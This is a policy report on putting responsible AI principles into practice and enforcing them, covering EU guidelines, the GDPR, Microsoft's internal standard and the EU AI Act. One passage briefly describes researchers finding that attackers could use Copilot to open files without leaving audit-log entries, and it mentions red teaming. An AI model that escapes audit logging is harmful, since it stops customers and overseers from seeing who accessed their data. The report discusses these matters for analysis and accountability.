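# Responsible AI principles in practice: how privacy, human autonomy, robustness and harm prevention are put into effect and enforced

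## What the principles say and what enforcing them requires

Responsible AI is the effort to build, use and govern artificial intelligence in ways that respect people's rights and protect them from harm. Since about 2016, governments, companies, professional bodies and campaign groups have issued hundreds of documents listing principles for it. Four commitments recur: AI should respect privacy, leave people in charge of their own decisions, work reliably, and do no harm. Hardly anyone objects to these commitments, but disputes arise over whether a particular chatbot, credit score or car complies with them, and who is liable if it doesn't.

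In this report, a principle is a general statement of what AI should respect, such as privacy, that does not include a test for compliance. A requirement is specific enough that someone can check whether a system meets it. An obligation is a requirement that the law imposes on a named party, with a consequence for breach. Soft law consists of guidelines, codes and pledges that guide conduct but that no court or regulator can enforce directly.

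### The European guidelines of 2019

The High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent panel that the European Commission had appointed, presented its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI on 8 April 2019. The group had published a draft in December 2018 and, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), received more than 500 comments on it. The final text sets out four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, meaning that people can find out how a system works and why it produced a given result. Under these, it lists seven requirements, which cover human agency and oversight, technical robustness, privacy and the handling of data, transparency, the fair treatment of different groups, effects on society and the environment, and accountability.

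Of the four commitments that recur across the field, this text therefore treats autonomy and harm prevention as principles, and privacy and robustness as requirements that serve mainly to prevent harm. A system should be accurate, secure and reliable, with a fallback plan for when something goes wrong, so that its failures hurt as few people as possible. The group treated a loss of privacy as a harm too. Autonomy has its own requirement, human agency and oversight, which a developer can meet by letting a person step in at each decision, monitor the system as it runs, or decide when, if at all, to use it.

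The ranking has practical consequences. Robustness is only as valuable as the purpose it serves, since a face-recognition system that never fails can still be used for unlawful surveillance. Privacy is harder to treat as only a means of preventing harm. Under European data protection law, collecting personal data unlawfully is itself a breach, and a regulator can fine the company without identifying a victim. The company cannot defend itself by saying that nobody suffered, as it fairly could if privacy were only a means of preventing harm.

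The word "requirement" is also too strong for most of the seven, which are still principles by the stricter definition above. For example, the guidelines say an AI system should be resilient and secure, but they set no failure rate at which it stops being so. The expert group tried to address this with an assessment list, which organisations tested in the second half of 2019 and the group published in final form in July 2020. Developers and users of AI fill in this checklist about themselves. They don't have to show the answers to anyone outside, and there is no penalty for a bad answer. Recital 27 of the EU's 2024 AI Act describes the seven as "seven non-binding ethical principles" rather than requirements.

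### From documents to binding law

The European text was one of many by then. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gathered 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI and recorded which values each one mentioned. They had no separate category for robustness, but counted safety and security under non-maleficence, the medical term for doing no harm. No value appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73, non-maleficence in 60, privacy in 47, and freedom and autonomy in 34, although respect for autonomy comes first on the European list.

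Those numbers are now out of date, and they always suggested more agreement than there was, because two documents can use the same word and recommend different things. On transparency, Jobin and colleagues found that data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits, while technical solutions came mostly from companies. The documents also came from a narrow part of the world, as American and British bodies had issued 34 of the 84, and no African or South American country had issued one of its own.

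It is now more useful to count the rules that bind someone. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) drew on researchers in 135 countries, who looked for national laws, policies and strategies on 17 topics, noted whether each was binding, and searched for signs that the government had acted on it. Their evidence covers November 2023 to September 2025. Each country receives a score out of 100, with 60% based on government policy, 30% on background conditions such as the rule of law, and 10% on the work of civil society groups. A country then loses points if there is credible evidence that its government used AI in unacceptable ways, such as for mass biometric surveillance.

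Of the 135 governments, 128 showed some commitment to responsible AI. The average score was about 35.

The gap between those two figures has several causes, the most visible of which is legal. Adams and colleagues count each country's framework on each topic as one case. In developed economies, 58% of cases rested on binding instruments, compared with 22% in developing economies. Between the index's first edition in 2024 and its second, the researchers recorded 76 gains in enforceability. Nine were in developing countries. The researchers attribute 51 of the 76 to the AI Act, which is counted separately for each EU country and each topic it covers. A single regulation therefore accounts for two thirds of the measured gains worldwide, although many of its duties did not yet apply when data collection closed.

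Some of those countries have gone further than the averages suggest. A Peruvian decree of 2025 covers 13 of the 17 topics, requires human review of AI-based systems, and prohibits systems that steer people's decisions through subliminal or deliberately misleading techniques. Ethiopia's data protection law of 2024 lets a person ask for human intervention when a decision about them is fully automated. Both give legal force to human autonomy. Adams and colleagues argue that binding law is generally scarce because many governments rely on technology companies for infrastructure and are seeking investment from them, which makes the companies hard to regulate.

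The researchers found signs of implementation in 55% of cases worldwide and in 45% of cases in developing countries. The most common activity was training. To put a framework into effect, 70 countries had run courses or workshops, while 28 had an independent oversight body and 22 had a system for monitoring and evaluation. The percentages probably overstate implementation, because they count activities such as workshops for civil servants, which offer no recourse to a person wronged by an AI system. They also understate it in one respect, since the researchers could count only what governments had made public.

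Governments are also more willing to regulate others than themselves. Only 18% of the countries require public bodies to disclose the algorithmic systems they use, the lowest figure for any of the 17 topics. The researchers also found credible evidence of unacceptable government uses of AI in 35 countries. The index covers only national governance, so assessing how a particular company or system behaves takes evidence from individual cases.

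### Why principles work better in medicine

Mittelstadt, an ethicist at the Oxford Internet Institute, offered one explanation for weak implementation before most of the laws existed. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) notes that lists of AI principles closely resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, doing no harm, and justice. It argues that these principles influence what medical practitioners do because of four surrounding conditions, and that AI development has none of them.

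Doctors and patients both want the patient to get well, and doctors have a legal fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests before their own. A software company, by contrast, owes its main fiduciary duty to its shareholders. The person its product assesses may not even be its customer, as when an insurer buys a system whose results affect applicants.

Medicine also has a long professional history and detailed norms of good conduct, shaped partly by its failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazi experiments on human beings, and in the United States the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers, by contrast, come from many disciplines, need no licence, and often never see the people their decisions affect.

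Medicine also has established methods for applying its principles. Doctors seldom reason directly from "do no harm" when treating patients. They follow hospital policies and precedents that ethics committees, licensing boards and professional societies have developed over decades. In AI, somebody has to turn each principle into mid-level norms and then into low-level requirements, making a contestable choice at each stage. Mittelstadt concluded from this that agreement on a principle does not ensure agreement on the requirements. For example, two companies may both endorse privacy, while one refuses to store conversations and the other stores them for years with the user's consent. Both can claim to have honoured the principle, and the principle doesn't determine which is right.

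Finally, doctors can be held to account by patients, who can sue for malpractice, and by medical boards, which can end their careers. A programmer whom the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) expels for violating its code of ethics can keep working as a programmer. Mittelstadt cites a study that found the ACM code had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. He also cites a meta-analysis of research on professional codes, which found that having a code made no discernible difference to unethical behaviour unless the organisation built it into its culture and actively enforced it.

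The comparison slightly overstates medicine's record. Mittelstadt acknowledged that medical codes have not prevented negligence and that reform often came only after a scandal. Still, more recent work supports his point about methods. Responsible AI UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a broad consensus on principles and a continuing struggle to turn them into daily practice, with an especially wide gap in healthcare. Ethics committees and licensing boards evidently do not tell hospitals how to specify a trustworthy diagnostic system.

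The usual reply to Mittelstadt is that principles were never meant to be enough on their own. They supply the vocabulary that legislators later use to write laws, and the EU is the best example. *Recital 7*, on the European Commission's information site for the AI Act, states that common rules for high-risk systems should take the 2019 guidelines into account. High-risk systems are those the Act regulates most strictly without banning them, such as software that screens job applicants. The 2024 Act made human oversight, robustness and data governance, all headings in the guidelines, legal requirements for these systems, but gave companies at least two years to comply. Principles may also make the rules work better. A doctor who believes in patient autonomy will take more trouble over informed consent than one who sees it as a form to be signed, and the same may be true of engineers.

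This only partly answers Mittelstadt's objection. Recitals explain a law's purpose and create no duties themselves, and a shared vocabulary does not prove that the guidelines caused the law. European legislators had demanded safe products and lawful data handling long before 2019. Mittelstadt wrote that the approach through principles could count as a success if a unified legal framework emerged from AI ethics, with clear duties towards users and the people the data is about. The AI Act meets part of that condition. It creates duties for the makers and users of AI systems, but does not oblige a developer to put users' interests ahead of its own. For most of the world the condition remains unmet, if 78% of cases in developing countries rest on soft law. Principles have proved useful as first drafts of legislation, but Mittelstadt's objection still largely holds where no legislature has taken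 them up.

### The GDPR

Mittelstadt named data protection as an exception to the lack of accountability. In Europe, the main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018. It governs the use of personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. An organisation needs a legal ground, such as consent or a contract, before it collects or uses such data. It must tell people what it is doing, keep to the purpose it announced, and collect no more than that purpose needs. The regulation also binds companies outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. Data protection authorities, which are independent public bodies in each member state, enforce the regulation. They can demand documents, order a company to stop using data, and impose fines. Where a company operates in several EU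 countries, the authority in the country of its main European base usually takes the lead. Under Article 83, fines for breaching the basic rules on data use or people's rights can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For lesser failings, such as inadequate records, the limit is €10 million or 2%, again whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €400 million for a serious breach, although the authority must keep the fine proportionate and the company can challenge it in court.

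The principles in Article 5 of the GDPR are about as general as anything in the 2019 guidelines. They require, for example, that personal data be accurate and secure. But an authority can investigate a breach of Article 5, unlike a breach of the guidelines, and impose a fine up to the higher of the GDPR's two limits. A vaguely worded rule can therefore be enforced, but someone with legal power has to be willing to decide what the words mean in a particular case.

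### From principle to sanction

It takes several steps to get from a principle to a fine, and a commitment can stall at any of them. For example, a clinic might use a chatbot that books appointments and stores what patients type.

The clinic turns the principle of privacy into a requirement that nobody keep a chatbot conversation for more than 30 days. The control, a technical or organisational measure that carries out the requirement, is a program that runs every night and deletes older conversations, including backups. As evidence that the control works, the clinic keeps a log of deletions, and once a month an auditor plants some invented conversations and checks 31 days later whether any remain. The obligation comes from the GDPR, under which an organisation may keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires and must be able to demonstrate that it complies. If the clinic fails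 to comply, the data protection authority can impose a sanction, such as an order to delete the data, a ban on using the chatbot or a fine.

Even in this small example, the steps do not fit together perfectly. The GDPR contains no 30-day limit. The clinic chose that number based on its own reading of the law, and an authority might decide that booking an appointment justifies keeping the conversation for only a week. The clinic would then be breaking the law while passing its own test every month. Even if the clinic's reading is correct, the control may be incomplete because the company that supplies the chatbot has kept a copy of the conversation to train its next model. The deletion log would still show no problem, since the auditor searched only the clinic's own computers.

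Organisations have more help with the middle steps than they had in 2019. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) illustrates reliability with a team that sets its target accuracy and failure thresholds before launch and then validates the system against them. Setting them first matters because a team that chooses the threshold after seeing the results can always pass. In November 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor (2025) published guidance on managing AI risks, with an annex of metrics and checklists for each phase of developing or buying a system. The guidance is for the EU's own institutions, which have a separate data protection law. Tools like these start to fill the gap in methods that Mittelstadt described, but a completed checklist doesn't show that its answers are true unless an outsider can test them.

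Five questions locate the point at which a commitment stalls:

1. Who owes the duty? An AI product often has one company that trains the model, another that builds the service and a third that uses it, and each can point to the others.
2. What exactly is required? "Respect autonomy" leaves the choice of action to the company, while "let the applicant have a person review the refusal" does not.
3. How is it measured? Some commitments allow a number, such as a failure rate. Others, such as freedom from manipulation, may come down to someone's judgement.
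4. Who can check? The answer may be the company alone, a paid auditor, a regulator with the power to demand documents, or any member of the public.
5. What follows a breach? It may be nothing, bad publicity, an order to change or withdraw the product, a fine, or damages for the people affected.

The questions apply equally to a company's internal rulebook, a statute, a chatbot under a national ban and a car's driver-assistance system, and a strong answer to one question can accompany a weak answer to another. For example, a company may hold itself to an exact standard that nobody outside can inspect, and a regulator may be able to impose enormous fines but have no agreed way to measure the conduct it is supposed to punish.

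## Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard: principles applied inside a company

Microsoft has six principles for AI: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. In 2019 it wrote the first version of an internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, to tell its engineers what those principles require. It published the second version in June 2022, after removing internal links and examples (Microsoft, 2022). Fourteen of this version's 17 goals have numbered requirements that a product team must carry out and document. The other three, on privacy, security and accessibility, only refer the team to separate company policies.

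### From a goal to a release decision

Goal A5, on human oversight and control, is the closest to the principle of human autonomy and applies to every AI system the company builds. Suppose a team is developing cameras that warn factory workers when they step too close to a machine. The team first names the people who will run the system, such as the shift supervisor who sees the alerts and the technician who can switch the cameras off. It then works out what screens, alerts and training those people need to understand what the system is for, interpret its warnings, and know when and how to override it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. If a customer is designing the screens, the team gives the customer guidance instead.

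Next, the team chooses a test of whether people can do these jobs in realistic conditions. It might measure how many supervisors recognise a false alarm and cancel it within ten seconds. The team sets a release criterion, say 95% of supervisors, and runs the test on a nearly finished version. These figures are hypothetical because the standard contains none for this goal, so each team picks its own metric and threshold.

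If only 80% of supervisors pass, the team has missed a release criterion and has to consult the project's reviewers and write a plan for managing the gap until it is closed. The requirement doesn't forbid a release in the meantime, though reviewers may have powers, not described in the published text, to stop one. The reliability goal is somewhat firmer. A team that cannot meet its own error rates has to reconsider what the product is for and change the customer documentation.

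The team uses all this work to write an impact assessment while it is still defining the product. The assessment covers the intended uses, the people the system could affect, and the harm that predictable failures could do to them. Reviewers must approve it before development starts. The team updates it at least once a year, when adding a new use, and before each new release stage.

Teams also use the assessment to identify the riskiest projects. They must report any "sensitive use" to the Office of Responsible AI, the company's central team for this work. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, a use is sensitive if the system could affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The factory cameras would qualify under the injury criterion, for which Microsoft's example is a workplace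 safety alert system. The office can then impose extra requirements. If a system for a sensitive use misses its release criteria, the office decides how to proceed, but the 2022 text doesn't specify the basis for that decision.

Most of these requirements concern procedure. An auditor could check whether the team named its supervisors, ran its test and wrote its plan, but the team could do all three and still build a product that supervisors find hard to override. The published text also includes no penalty for a team that skips a step.

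Microsoft has since rewritten the standard, which now separates the rules for building AI from those for deploying other companies' AI products and distinguishes between models, platforms and finished applications. Core requirements apply in every case, and others apply only in certain scenarios. For example, a new policy on sensitive interactions requires teams to curb human-like behaviour in chatbots and help users avoid emotional entanglement. The transparency report explains how the new version is organised but does not list each requirement, so the 2022 text, though out of date, shows in more detail what engineers have to do.

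### Products that changed

In its clearest withdrawal, Microsoft (2022) announced alongside its 2022 standard that it would retire face-analysis features designed to infer people's emotions, and others that estimated their age and gender. The standard's "fit for purpose" goal requires evidence that a product solves the problem it is meant to solve. That evidence is hard to provide for emotion inference, because scientists do not agree on what emotions are or whether a face reveals them. Microsoft also restricted facial recognition and Custom Neural Voice, which imitates a real person's voice, to customers whose intended use it had approved.

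Microsoft changed its speech recognition product before the rule existed. In 2020, outside academic researchers found that speech-to-text systems from several large companies, including Microsoft, made nearly twice as many errors with Black speakers as with white speakers. Microsoft brought in an expert on language and society and set out to collect more varied recordings. According to Microsoft, the standard records the approach it followed to make that improvement. The rule may well have prevented similar failures later.

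More recently, Microsoft has mostly made changes before launch. While testing its image generator MAI-Image-1, the company noticed that a request for people on a trampoline could produce pictures of children, whom the user hadn't mentioned. The team made the safety filter more sensitive and accepted that it would also block some harmless images. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, went through a sensitive-use review. It asks for approval before it sends or modifies anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instruction. It also refuses to evaluate an individual employee's performance. More than 250 clinicians helped test Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, and in May 2026 the company released it only to selected adults in the United States.

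These changes are real, and some required the company to give up some convenience or sales. But Microsoft chose which cases to describe, and each of the 2026 examples ends with a launch.

### What outsiders cannot verify

Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft carried out more than 450 sensitive-use reviews and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products or features. Its account of these reviews does not include how many products it refused, delayed or altered, so readers cannot tell from the totals how strict the reviews were.

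It is also hard to judge from the totals how thorough a review was. For generative AI, an employee answers a few factual questions, and an automated process then selects the requirements that apply. Microsoft has added quality checks to this process, but it doesn't report how often the checks find that a team has understated a risk.

Test results have the same problem. Staff reviewed more than 2,000 images from the successor model, MAI-Image-2, and found "only a very small number" that were potentially harmful. Microsoft judged the risk to be low but did not publish the count or the threshold. Two such images would be a rate of about 0.1%, and twenty would be about 1%. If users asked for the same things as the testers, a service producing a million images a day would produce about 1,000 potentially harmful images a day at the lower rate and 10,000 at the higher.

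Some outsiders do examine Microsoft's AI systems. Microsoft worked with ten firms on red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and with eight firms and government institutes on dangers such as biological weapons. It also has testing agreements with government institutes in the United States and Britain. *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), a Microsoft report, also says that several products, including GitHub Copilot, are certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certification covers the company's management system, so it doesn't show that a particular answer from Copilot is safe or correct.

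Independent researchers can also find problems without an invitation. Some discovered that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving an entry in the audit log, which customers rely on to see who has opened what. Microsoft then searched more than 90 million security logs, found no evidence of harm to customers, and fixed the fault. Outsiders could confirm the fault by testing it themselves, but customers have to take Microsoft's word for what the search found.

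### What studies of such programmes have found

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies, published up to August 2025, of people who put responsible AI into practice at companies. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they know the subject well, but their employer has an interest in it. The paper's conclusions are nonetheless unflattering to the industry.

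Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, with some using more than one method. Only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews are useful for learning why an engineer skipped a fairness test, but they are a poor way to find out whether a review programme makes products less harmful, because that requires a comparison with what would have happened without the programme. People who agree to be interviewed about responsible AI may also care about it more than their colleagues do.

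Developers' awareness of AI ethics has risen. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their jobs, and some believed their work raised no such issues. Later studies describe staff in ordinary engineering roles who can explain why these things matter. The studies sampled different people, which could explain part of the change. One study avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 people in 2020 and again in 2023, when they reported that the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

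Responsible AI work has also become more routine. Early studies found fairness tests that began with a chance discovery or an informal conversation between colleagues. Since 2023, researchers have more often found specialised jobs, regular testing procedures and documentation that counts towards an employee's performance targets. Microsoft's standard fits this pattern, with its templates, named reviewers and annual updates.

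Training has not kept up, and Deng and colleagues counted more than 120 papers in which even the people assigned to this work often lacked the expertise for it. Some engineers tried to remove bias by deleting the column for sex from their data, although other columns can reveal the same information. Others ran every fairness metric in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picked results that made the model look fair. Microsoft's standard lets each team choose its own metrics, so it depends heavily on the team's expertise.

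Organisational support is the other persistent weakness. More than 120 papers also report that companies give this work lower priority than building and launching products. Staff describe small teams, short deadlines and resistance from managers when a safeguard would delay a launch. Several fear that their reviews are becoming box-ticking exercises. The problem tends to be worse at startups, which are often struggling to survive and have no dedicated team. These counts show how often researchers encountered the problem, not what share of companies have it.

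The review also found that law strengthens the position of staff who want safeguards. Managers who resist ethical arguments may still pay for work that avoids trouble with regulators, sometimes before a new law takes effect. But Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up committees and paperwork that satisfy the regulator but barely change its products. They also note that few of the studies deal with generative AI, so the findings may not apply to the products that now dominate Microsoft's reviews.

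### Does reading a code of ethics change decisions?

One of the few direct tests, the study of the ACM code of ethics that Mittelstadt cited, came before most of this research. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as a lead developer. A randomly chosen half read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the ACM code, saw a short version of the code, and could open the full text.

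Participants then read 11 short scenarios and, for each, chose one of two actions or said they were unsure. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run more cleanly during inspections. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had the code of ethics said they would build the test-evading software, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not have it. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups in any scenario, for students or professionals.

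This evidence is weaker than it may appear. In the emissions scenario, the professionals with the code were about 5 percentage points more likely to choose the cheating software, but the groups were so small that the margin of error was roughly 19 points either way. The experiment would probably have missed a 10-point reduction in cheating. The comparison group had also just read that their employer valued ethics, so the experiment tested what the code adds to a general appeal to ethics. Participants also risked nothing, whereas a real developer might lose a job by refusing.

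Several experiments in other fields found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code in front of them, but others found no effect. McNamara and colleagues found that none of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story chose to build the cheating software. The researchers had not assigned anyone to know the story, so those students may have differed from the rest in other ways, but the result suggests that a concrete example of harm could influence developers more than a list of duties.

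This evidence doesn't establish whether Microsoft's programme works. McNamara and colleagues tested the effect of reading a document, but Microsoft also has reviewers who must approve a project before development begins. To test the effect of these reviews, a company could randomly assign comparable low-risk products to a full or a light review and count the failures after launch.

Evidence on technical controls is similarly thin. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of ways to build these principles into working AI systems, such as software that blocks an update when a safety check fails. Many proposed a design or built a prototype, but fewer evaluated one in realistic conditions or over a long period.

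### The dispute over the "gap"

Some scholars dispute the assumption, common in this research, that principles exist at the top of an organisation and are lost as they pass down through it. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design, study or govern AI systems meant to combat human trafficking. They chose this field because commercial pressure is a less convincing explanation for failure there. The police, charities, researchers and companies involved broadly share the aim of stopping exploitation, yet they disagree about what responsible action requires.

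They argue that people discover what a principle means while making decisions that look purely technical. For example, a developer may want software to flag online advertisements that suggest trafficking. Some of the features it looks for also appear in advertisements by people who sell sex by choice, so whoever chooses which features count as evidence also decides who may come under police surveillance. An investigator may worry most about missing a victim, and a support worker about exposing someone to harm, without either of them misapplying a principle.

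Do-Ngoc and Carmel follow a concern through four stages. Someone has to notice it, judge it important and be in a position to act on it, and the result has to become part of the system or its rules. A concern can be lost at any stage, even when everyone is sincere. In *The Gaps that Never Were* (2025), Ruster and Davis had already questioned the idea of a gap between principles and practice, and Do-Ngoc and Carmel cite them for the view that the two shape each other. On this account, more training and stricter compliance will not be enough. Organisations also need ways for the people a system affects to influence its design.

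Fourteen interviews, several of them arranged through professional contacts, cannot show how common this is, and the argument doesn't replace the commercial explanation in companies where staff report that deadlines cut their testing short. It does explain why two honest teams at Microsoft could read "human oversight" differently and set very different thresholds. The argument is strongest against claims of a gap between principles and practice, and much weaker once a team has set a definite requirement. If the team promised that 95% of supervisors would be able to cancel a false alarm and only 80% can, there is a gap between what it promised and what it achieved, whatever the history of the principle behind it.

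### Rules that a company can rewrite

A company can drop even a definite requirement that it has set for itself. Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. The principles listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. This was one of the more specific promises in the field, since an outsider who learned of a weapons contract could have said that Google had broken it.

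In February 2025 Google removed the list. It now promises human oversight, due diligence, and alignment with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Senior executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. The new commitment leaves far more to the company's judgement than the prohibition it replaced. Google didn't need consent for the change from a regulator, its users or the employees whose protest had led to the original pledge.

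A company can also use this freedom to improve its rules. Microsoft's new policy on emotional entanglement responds to a risk that hardly featured in its 2022 standard, and the company could adopt it without waiting for a legislature. But Microsoft can also drop the policy if it proves expensive, and it warns on the last page of the 2022 standard that the document's contents may change without notice. The safety commitments of frontier AI developers have the same weakness.

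### When a promise becomes enforceable

Outsiders can enforce a company's own rules when the law treats them as promises. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC, the country's main consumer protection agency, can act against a company that misleads consumers about something likely to affect their choices, even without an AI law.

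Everalbum, a California company, ran a photo storage app called Ever, which used facial recognition to group pictures by the people in them. According to the FTC's complaint, the company told users that it would not apply facial recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on. For most users, it was on by default until April 2019, and they couldn't turn it off. The company also promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but kept them until at least October 2019. Everalbum extracted millions of faces from users' photos and combined them with public datasets to develop facial recognition technology, which it also sold to business customers.

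The FTC announced a settlement with Everalbum in January 2021 and made it final that May. Everalbum had to delete the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts, the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without consent, and any facial recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos. The order to delete models was the most important part, because a company that only has to delete photos can keep the commercial value it has already extracted from them. The settlement included no fine, but losing a model can cost a company more than a fine.

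The case depended on specific statements to consumers that the FTC could compare with what the software did. A general promise to respect privacy would have given it much less to compare. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 makes this distinction explicit. A company that breaks a code of conduct can be guilty of misleading consumers, but only if it told them it was bound by the code and the commitment it broke was firm and verifiable rather than aspirational.

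Microsoft's standard would be an awkward basis for an FTC deception case. It is written for employees and leaves most thresholds to them, and Microsoft warns that it may change. The documents that Microsoft gives its customers would be a better basis, because the standard requires them to state a product's intended uses, limitations and evidence of accuracy. If Microsoft published an error rate that its own tests contradicted, the FTC could treat that as deception. A dangerously high error rate would be much harder to challenge if Microsoft reported it accurately, since deception law punishes a company for misdescribing its product. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep public commitments vague.

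## The EU AI Act: principles written into product law

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, although many of its rules start later. Companies cannot rewrite it the way Google rewrote its own principles, but software companies still make many of the judgements under the Act that Microsoft's teams make under their internal standard, including what error rate is low enough. For most high-risk systems, the company that built the product also decides whether it complies.

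### From ethics guidelines to product safety

*Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) describes the Act's duties for high-risk systems as closely aligned with the seven requirements of 2019. Human oversight became Article 14, robustness Article 15 and data governance Article 10, while privacy remained under the GDPR. Transparency became a duty to document the system and give its users instructions, and accountability became a duty to run a quality management system. Fairness appears mainly as a duty to look for bias in the data. The requirement on society and the environment has no equivalent among the high-risk duties, and the Act only encourages voluntary codes of conduct on it.

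The AI Act takes its legal structure from product safety law. The Commission traced this structure to the "New Approach" of 1985 in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman. Under this approach, legislators write only the essential requirements, such as that a toy must not poison a child, and technical bodies work out the details in standards. The manufacturer shows that its product meets the requirements, attaches the CE mark and can then sell the product anywhere in the EU. National market surveillance authorities inspect products already on sale and can order dangerous ones off the market.

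Testing a product before it is sold works better for toys than for hiring software. A laboratory can measure the lead in a toy's paint, and the amount is the same whichever child plays with it. A hiring program may treat applicants fairly at one employer and unfairly at another, where different people apply or managers ignore the instructions. The Act therefore also regulates organisations that use AI, whereas product safety law mostly doesn't regulate a product's users.

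### Levels of risk

The strictness of the Act's requirements depends mainly on a system's purpose. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide to the law, describes four levels of risk.

The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, scraping facial images to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Microsoft voluntarily retired its emotion-inference features and could in principle bring them back, but no company may now sell such a feature for use on employees in the EU, except for medical or safety reasons. The newest ban, on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexualised images of real people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026.

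High-risk systems fall into two groups. Some are safety components of products that already need outside assessment under EU law, such as software in a surgical robot. Others serve a purpose listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. A provider can argue that a system on this list is not high-risk because it does only a narrow task, such as finding duplicate applications. The provider must then write down its reasons and register the system. A system that profiles people never qualifies for this exemption.

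Below this level, the Act mostly requires openness. For example, chatbot users must be able to tell they are dealing with a machine. The Act sets no specific duties for spam filters and most other software. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, which developers can build into many products.

### Provider and deployer

The Act divides the duties for high-risk systems mainly between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its work. Most duties fall on the provider because it controls the design.

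A deployer can become a provider without meaning to. An employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs has changed the chatbot's intended purpose to a high-risk one, and would then take on all of a provider's duties for a system it did not build. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, specifies that the chatbot company must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and give the employer enough access to test the system. These obligations don't apply if the company has clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. A clause in the chatbot's terms of use could therefore leave the employer responsible for proving things that only the chatbot company knows.

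### A program that ranks job applicants

Suppose a software company sells a program that reads CVs and gives every applicant a score from 0 to 100. A supermarket chain uses it to choose 50 of 1,000 applicants for interview. The software company is the provider and the chain is the deployer. The program evaluates people using their personal data, which counts as profiling, so the provider cannot use the exemption for narrow tasks. If the provider launches the program after the high-risk rules start to apply, on 2 December 2027, it has to take the following steps.

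Under Article 9, the provider must identify the risks to applicants' health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It might find that the program gives lower scores to people who took time off to raise children, and that busy managers will reject everyone scoring below 60 without reading their CVs. It must then reduce these risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those that remain, and inform and train its customers. Here it could stop the program from counting career breaks and hide each score until a manager has opened the CV.

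Before launch, the provider tests the program against metrics and thresholds it set in advance. The Act requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" but gives no figure, so the provider has to choose one and may later have to defend its choice to an authority that can fine it. After launch, the provider must collect information about how the program performs and use it to reassess the risks.

Article 10 requires the data used for training and testing to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. A program trained on the hiring records of companies that mostly chose men could reproduce that preference. The provider has to examine the data for such biases and take measures against them. To find out whether the program disadvantages an ethnic minority, the provider may need to know applicants' ethnicity, which the GDPR generally protects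 from this kind of use. The amended Act allows an exception where no other data would do. The provider must then restrict access to the ethnicity data, keep it from other parties and delete it after correcting the bias.

Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation of the program's purpose, design, data, tests and oversight arrangements before the program goes on sale. The provider must keep this documentation for ten years, and smaller companies can use a simplified form. Article 12 requires the program to log events automatically so that its behaviour can be traced later. The provider and deployer must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. The logs may therefore be gone if an applicant first suspects discrimination a year later.

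The provider must also build in human oversight (Article 14) and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15). Article 17 requires the provider to cover all these requirements in a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and changing its products, with named people responsible for each part. Microsoft's internal standard serves a similar purpose, but the Act makes such a system compulsory.

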